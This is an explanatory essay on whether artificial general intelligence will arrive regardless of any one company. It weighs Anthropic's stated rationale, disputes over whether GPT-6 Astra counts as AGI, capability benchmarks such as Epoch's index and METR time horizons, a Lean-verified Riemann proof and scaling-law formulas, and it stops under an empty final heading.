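# Whether artificial general intelligence will arrive regardless of any one company

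## What the claim says and what it depends on

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that systems smarter than the smartest humans are coming, whichever company builds them. On this view, broad competition and growing computing power drive progress, so one developer's exit would change the outcome little. That outcome is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a further stage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Rafizadeh, *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*).

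Companies act on this belief. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history but builds it anyway. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls this a "calculated bet" on the grounds that, if powerful AI "is coming regardless", developers who care about safety should be at the frontier (the highest capability that any existing system has reached) rather than leave it to developers who care less.

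Retellings tend to drop the "if". Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026), a news report on the January 2026 document, says the company believes outright that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one firm builds it. Anthropic's older *Core views on AI safety* (2023) falls somewhere between the conditional and unconditional versions. It attributes progress to training data, computation and better algorithms, and considers continued rapid progress more likely than not, but grants that progress might slow or halt and that the whole picture could be wrong.

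How good Anthropic's bet is depends on how true it is that AGI will arrive regardless. If the world would get AGI ten years later without Anthropic, the company's work takes ten years of preparation away from everyone else. If the difference is six weeks, the loss is small. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this worry in 2023, when it wrote that safety research must not end up speeding the deployment of dangerous systems.

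Other people make the claim without referring to any company. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, written in autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. Alexander quotes the psychologist's objection that an intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can only know what observation and experiment supply. Alexander's argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it gives no date, and it assumes that the series won't level off below human intelligence.

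In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes inevitability as a story that technology leaders push, along with the story that only they can keep humanity safe from what they make. This criticism is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

Some people say superintelligence is coming but also question whether it is inevitable. These views are compatible, because something can be close and still avoidable. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving." In the same post, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

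### How companies build a frontier model

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set most of them during pretraining, when the model predicts each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model assigns to the tokens that actually came next. It does this by lowering the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

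*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* includes Musser's interview with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting words, which sounds like a narrow skill, is a special one because a system can't do it well without picking up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or working through a proof. A checker, such as a test suite, a person or another model, scores each attempt, and the training program makes the high-scoring approaches more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, credits the result to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is the effort to make a model do what people intend. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says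 as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI used more than 100,000 processors at one site in Texas for the training run, its largest so far, and for the first time gave other models a significant part in supervising it.

Developers can also spend computing power when a finished model is used, by letting it write out long reasoning before it answers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems, reports Astra's results on the same games at several reasoning settings. The score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. More reasoning did not always raise the score, however, as Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, about twice its result at low effort. The maximum-effort run was also the cheapest, at about $26,000 compared with nearly $50,000 with reasoning off, perhaps because a model that reasons longer before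 a move wastes fewer moves.

Those scores come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing systems with one another or with humans. The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and the rules. Before launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. It set the human baseline at the median number of actions taken by those who finished a level.

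A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tasks and stores its notes. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The higher score got more attention. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model scored with the standard harness, when the fair comparison was between 62.7% and 7.8%. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

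### The leading developers in late 2026

Four American companies are at or near the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models that they released in 2026 up to 18 November, with 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Twelve of the 44 came out in the last six weeks of that period. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November. The Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen4-Max during the same period.

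Which company leads depends on the measure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent score that both companies cite. That was before OpenAI's November release. In the newsletter *AI*, the commentator Parekh (2026) calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

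Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, gives quite a different picture. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts Google models in the top three places for 16–22 November, then Meta, then six Anthropic models, with nothing from OpenAI in the top ten. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd. Its rating was 39 points below the leader's, so by the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. But votes show which answers people prefer, and the models may differ more on difficult work than their ratings suggest.

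### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide for themselves, Axios reported. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Fox Business, 2026). Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia's chips trained the model. According to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, neither man gave a definition or a test, and there is no generally accepted test.

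So the answer depends on the definition. Agüera y Arcas judges by generality alone, and by that standard Astra qualifies easily, as did the language models of 2023, which could do many things nobody had trained them to do. Musser points out that generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

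Huang had accepted a different definition six months earlier. On a podcast in March 2026, the host, Lex Fridman, proposed defining AGI as a system that could create and run a billion-dollar technology company, and Huang replied that we already had it. He was thinking of an app that becomes popular for a few months and then fades. The Hans India's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

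ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra comes close to that on ARC Prize's games. With the OpenAI-designed features, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declines to call it AGI because the games have closed goals and fixed mechanics, which the real world lacks. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh goes further. He says the benchmark measures one part of general intelligence, and that probably no single test will ever be enough because AGI is meant to be general.

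The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a stricter standard. They listed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to that list when he answered Huang. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the analyst firm Forrester, responds that several of the ten tasks describe something more like superintelligence, and that critics keep raising the standard. It considers Astra a low grade of AGI.

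It is debatable whether Astra matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and matching them at all such tasks looks out of reach for this model. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests don't share a scale, but Astra's performance is clearly uneven. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself and that it lacks a creative spark. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, doesn't settle whether Astra meets either standard, because a stronger internal model produced it and Astra only helped check it.

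Some computer scientists think the dispute doesn't matter, because AGI isn't a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects on the world. In their view, no level of AI capability marks a break, and the economic effects of any level have to wait for products, trained staff, reorganised firms and new rules, which took decades for electricity and for computers. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and what a system can do only loosely predicts its effects. If this argument is right, we could only say in retrospect that a system had been AGI.

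This seems right about the economy but is less convincing about what happens inside a developer, where a system able to do the company's own research could matter long before anyone else adopted it. A date for AGI is therefore meaningful only if the forecaster specifies which capability they mean.

### Three claims in one sentence

"AGI is coming regardless" can mean that someone will eventually build it, that removing any one company would hardly change the date, or that nothing can stop it. People switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, but evidence for one may not support another.

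The claim about removing a company is the easiest to make precise. Call the replacement delay the extra time that AGI would take to arrive if one named company stopped for good:

replacement delay = (arrival date without the company) − (arrival date with it)

If AGI would arrive in March 2030 with the company and in September 2030 without it, losing the company would delay AGI by six months. Nobody can observe both dates, so any figure for the delay is an estimate, and it applies only to one company at one time. It is also a poor guide to what would happen if several companies stopped together. Suppose that losing any one of four developers would delay AGI by three months. If all four stopped, the delay could be a decade, because each three-month figure assumes that the other three carry on.

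Calling the arrival of AGI "reliable" is a weaker claim than calling it "inevitable". Engineers call a power grid reliable when it keeps running after the loss of any one station, even though a storm that brings down every line would still black it out. The arrival of AGI would be reliable in this sense if it would still happen after the loss of any one developer. To be inevitable, it would also have to happen despite anything that might hit all developers at once, such as a treaty or a war over chip factories. Having many rival developers is a good reason to call AGI's arrival reliable, but isn't enough on its own to show that it is inevitable.

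None of the three claims is a prediction that AGI is near. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long warning that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate the risks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In it, he granted that AI "may simply not advance anywhere near as fast as I imagine", a point Zvi specifically agrees with in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Someone could accept this possibility and still think AGI is unstoppable in the long run.

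### The premises

Seven premises do the work, in different combinations. The table sets each of them against the three claims.

| Premise | Someone will eventually build AGI | Losing one company hardly changes the date | Nothing can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems are improving fast | No need; slow progress would do | Helps, since rivals close a given gap sooner | No need |
| Others can buy or learn the inputs (chips, data, methods, skilled staff) | No need | Essential | Essential |
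| Several developers could replace the leader | No need | Essential | Essential |
| Those developers would want to | At least one must, at some point | Essential | Essential, whatever the pressure on them |
| Nothing stops them all | Nothing stops them for ever | Mostly no need | Essential, and in the form "nothing could" |
| No company pulls out of reach | No need | Essential | Essential, or that company becomes the place to intervene |
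| The path leads to AGI | Some path must, old or new | Essential, or there is no date to change | Essential |

The entry for "nothing stops them all" in the middle column reflects how the claim about losing one company works, which is by comparing a history with the company to one without it. If a treaty halted every developer, AGI would arrive in neither history, so the company's exit would make no difference. The exception is an exit that causes the general halt. For instance, a leading developer might close after a disaster with its own model, and governments might then shut down the rest.

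"The path leads to AGI" also covers two different beliefs. One is that someone will eventually build AGI, which requires only that some method works and that people keep looking for it, perhaps for a century. The other is that today's companies are a few years from it, which depends on pretraining, reinforcement learning and more computing power being enough, or nearly so. Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, doubts that present systems should be called "general", because a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the whole internet first. If he is right, the leading companies could all be replaceable and all be pursuing the wrong approach.

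## How fast AI systems have improved

Rapid improvement is probably the best documented of the seven premises, but the measurements are hard to combine into a single trend. Once models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it can't be used to tell them apart, and the harder test that replaces it has its own scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had this problem when comparing GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Most tests on which GPT-3 had scored above a trivial level were close to saturated before GPT-5 came out. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini had already scored 99% on the programming test HumanEval. To address this, Epoch built an index that puts many benchmarks on a common scale. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people.

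### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which Epoch estimates from dozens of benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counted 37 of them in spring 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven more joined in the summer. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch gives each model a capability C, gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

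expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it. A fitting program looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. No model has to take every test. If GPT-4 took only an easy benchmark and GPT-6 Astra only a hard one, a third model's scores on both would show how much harder the second benchmark is, which is enough to compare GPT-4 with Astra.

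Epoch set the scale's arbitrary units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of 125.8 and Astra (September 2026) a score of 167, so the frontier rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Epoch's own trend, fitted to more models than these three, is 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Todd writes that Epoch dates the start of the faster trend to early 2024, when many people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since September, so 167 is unlikely to be the top score at the end of the year.

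Companies also keep their own versions of the index, and these tend to show faster progress. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from that assessment.

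One company can speed up without the whole frontier speeding up. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Outsiders converted its score to about 161 on Epoch's scale, the ECI, which is close to the industry trend. According to Todd, Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may simply have caught up. He also suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while Epoch's gives more weight to progress in difficult mathematics. So the measured speed depends partly on which skills the index counts.

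The formula also treats capability as one quantity, which hides how uneven these systems are. In July 2026, Epoch published a test in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. The results showed little evidence that the models learned from their earlier games. A model could gain many points on the ECI without getting any better at this kind of learning.

### How METR measures a time horizon

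A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR derives it in four steps:

1. It collects tasks with a wide range of difficulty, mostly in software. The original suite combined three sets, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One had 66 small steps that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and another had research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours.
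2. Skilled people do the tasks, and their completion times become the measure of difficulty. A one-hour task counts as harder than a one-minute task, whatever it involves.
3. The model attempts each task, usually several times, and a program scores the attempts.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives 50% when t equals h. The parameter b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives a success rate of 80%.

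The choice between the 50% and 80% thresholds makes a large difference. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). Those numbers imply that each doubling of a task's length cut the model's odds of success by about a third. Extended further, the same curve would reach 95% success at tasks of about two minutes and 99% at about seven seconds. The curve is unreliable that far out, since a few faulty tasks could distort it, but it gives some idea of how far a "five-hour" model is from doing five hours of work dependably. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the whole graph because he thinks reliability is the main problem with these systems and a 50% threshold doesn't measure it.

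The 50% series has nevertheless risen enormously. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists its values up to Claude Opus 4.6, and METR added one for Mythos in May.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
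| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

People quote several doubling times for this series, and most are correct for some period. METR's first study found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold growth a year. Its January 2026 revision (METR 2026) found a doubling time of 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024; the latter would mean about 17-fold growth a year. Most estimates from later in 2026 are near four months, or eightfold growth a year.

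Some of the difference comes from the tasks. The January revision used a larger suite, and METR says the trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell while those for recent ones rose. Epoch calculated that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's under the old suite. In the revised table, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes and GPT-4's is 3.5 minutes, a ratio of about 61, although neither model had changed. METR reasonably considers the new doubling time consistent with the uncertainty in the old one, but this also means the data can barely settle whether horizons double every three months or every five.

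### Why the measure reached its ceiling

METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which requires tasks that the model fails. It ran short of them in early 2026. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and the longest took about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which left little to limit the upper end of its estimate, and METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". METR now considers any estimate above 16 hours on that suite unreliable, and Mythos had already reached that level.

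Marcus points out that the ceiling applies only to the 50% figure, because Mythos still fails many of METR's tasks at an 80% success threshold. Todd had used Mythos's score on Anthropic's index to predict a time horizon of about 6 hours at that threshold, but METR's chart shows about 4. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization has limited staff time, so it tests some models months after their release and never tests others.

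On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on skills that matter for automating AI research. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

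AI systems do much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or slow to appear. Choosing a new research direction has both problems. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

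### Two hard benchmarks

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, in March 2026. The best score by a frontier model at the time was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September with the standard harness.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch replaced it with a corrected set of 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

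The two FrontierMath figures are not strictly comparable because some early models may have lost marks for correct answers, but this can't account for much of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, a perfect model would still have scored 58%, and the best model scored 5%.

Steady gains in capability can take scores on a benchmark from near zero to nearly 100% within months if its problems are of similar difficulty to one another, so neither benchmark proves a sudden acceleration. Under the formula behind the ECI, scores stay near zero while models are far below a benchmark's difficulty, climb steeply as they approach it, and level off near 100%.

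### The mathematical results of November 2026

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. Mathematicians have proved many other results by assuming the hypothesis is true.

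Alpöge published a four-page note and, instead of an ordinary paper, a proof of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A Lean proof can still mislead in two ways. The code might state a slightly different theorem from the famous one, or it might rely on an unproved assumption. A reader can check for both problems without understanding the proof.

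The checking was unusually quick. On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, certified that the statement and proof were correct (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). They ran several proof checkers on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately compiled all 175,187 files. He found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and that its statement matches the one in the library, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He had finished by 27 November, and all the main checks had succeeded (Inc. Russia).

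Alpöge also claims the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a much broader statement. The joint certificate covers only the classical hypothesis (IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). Sutherland's comparison included statements related to the generalized version, so that claim has had some outside checking, but less than the classical one.

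James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said that no human yet fully understands the proof. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that nobody had written a complete explanation for people. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Zvi, *AI #196*), which should help people understand it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether Alpöge qualifies. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*).

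Other claims from the same month are less secure. Zvi lists a proof by Anthropic that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem in computer science, but mentions no outside check. Two other claims are in physics, and Lean can't be used to check whether a physical theory describes the world. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with Astra on an 83-page paper about a mathematical approach to quantizing gravity, which physicists are still debating. Nathaniel Craig used the same model to propose a way of describing the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice of points in space and time, a problem more than 50 years old. Craig says the approach needs more work before anyone can use it.

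The Riemann proof shows that language models can do more than repeat mathematics they have seen. It is less useful for measuring how fast AI has improved, because it is one success and we don't know how many similar attempts failed. Claude also didn't work alone. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach over about six weeks, and that Claude supplied important ideas and outpaced him near the end. The proof is also in mathematics, where, as in programming, a machine can check the answer.

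### Benchmarks and real research work

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that a program must be able to score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Until autumn 2026, critics who made this argument had little data on real work to compare with the graph.

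OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed at tasks inside the companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures to argue that the best-known charts badly overstate what AI can do. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is generous, because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He then estimated what METR's measure would give for the same models, using a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the horizons he calculated from the companies' data.

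More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing. A constant gap would only cause a delay, since even a hundredfold difference is about seven doublings. But he says that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than in either the extrapolated METR trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress.

Differences in how each side measures human time may explain part of the gaps Naam reports. METR times a generally skilled programmer, but someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. Dividing his gaps by ten leaves a factor of three or four, which is seven or eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Ten is the top of the range, so the remaining gap may be larger. The benchmark side of the comparison is also a projection, because METR's old suite couldn't measure models this capable.

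OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses to these figures, taking three hours and six hours as typical lengths, the 50% horizon rose from a little under an hour to more than two hours, doubling about every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend.

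The same rough calculation supports Naam at an 80% success rate, where the horizon stays at around a quarter of an hour. This is weak evidence because it extrapolates the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of minutes, but it suggests how both sides can be right. OpenAI's agents have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, and only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones. The progress on long tasks matters more to people who can easily check an agent's work, but leaving an agent unsupervised requires reliability.

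OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder work, the success rates understate the gains. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

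On balance, Naam is right about the level. A horizon of many hours on METR's suite doesn't mean that a company can give an agent a day's worth of research and expect the agent to complete it. His claim about the rate is less well supported, because it rests on a few months of data from one company, measured at one success rate, and the tasks may have changed during that time.

### What the trend leaves open

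The record has passed between companies without an obvious break in the trend. OpenAI's models had the longest time horizons up to GPT-5, and Anthropic's did in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had the top ARC-AGI-3 score in March and July, and OpenAI took it in September. We would expect this if several companies can push the frontier forward. But none of them left the field, and each could learn from what the others released, so this doesn't show what would happen if one left.

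All of these series plot capability against time, but time alone doesn't improve a model. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A trend that depends on spending would slow if spending slowed.

The series also don't show where the improvement will end. Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential until shortly before it slows, and no ECI score marks the arrival of AGI. Using these trends to predict when AGI will arrive therefore requires further assumptions about what will keep the scores rising and how high they must go.

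## How computing power and research turn into capability

A developer can improve a model by using more computing power to train it, finding methods that get more out of the same power, or letting the finished model work longer on each problem. If any well-funded company can do all three, the trends could continue without the current leader. The evidence is best for training, where researchers have published formulas that relate results to compute, the number of calculations in a training run. They count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

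### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Error is usually measured by the loss that developers minimize during pretraining, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they scaled up. The design of the network had little effect on the loss, even when they changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40.

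"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that when compute was used in the best way the researchers could find, a model's loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Another 11% cut takes another tenfold increase, so steady progress on this measure requires compute to grow exponentially.

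Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models and only a little into more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found instead that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Training programs make smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run goes on, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule of adjustments however long the run was. This made training on less data look worse than it was. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind corrected this by training over 400 models and matching each schedule to the length of the run.

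DeepMind tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The same paper proposed the formula that researchers still use:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
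- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the two extra losses shrink.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more training data.

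The first published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the colours of the dots in one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They imply that the best use of a training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla. The original constants implied about 70.

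With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss should be 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. If DeepMind had used ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data, the part of the loss that training can remove would have fallen by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104, but the total would have fallen by less than 3%, to 1.921. The model would then typically give the correct next token a 14.6% chance instead of 13.9%. A perfect model would give it 16.2%.

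The 11% from Kaplan's formula is a share of the whole loss, because that formula has no term for the minimum loss, E. The formula could only hold while models' losses were well above that minimum, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve would have to flatten eventually.

### From prediction error to abilities

We can't tell from the loss alone whether a rise from 13.9% to 14.6% is trivial. The loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with difficult reasoning. A model that learned long division would improve on only a tiny fraction of them, so its loss might hardly change.

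Abilities, like benchmark scores, can jump while the underlying skill improves smoothly. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish the task without a mistake about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so about 82% of the time, and someone who measured only completed tasks would see a sudden new ability.

These jumps partly cancel out across many tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), cites a 2024 study by Owen, which found that average benchmark performance is fairly predictable from compute. A developer can therefore estimate roughly how good its next model will be overall, but not when a model will be able to choose a promising research direction. Most definitions of AGI depend on specific abilities like this, so scaling laws can't predict when AGI will arrive.

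### How fast the inputs are growing

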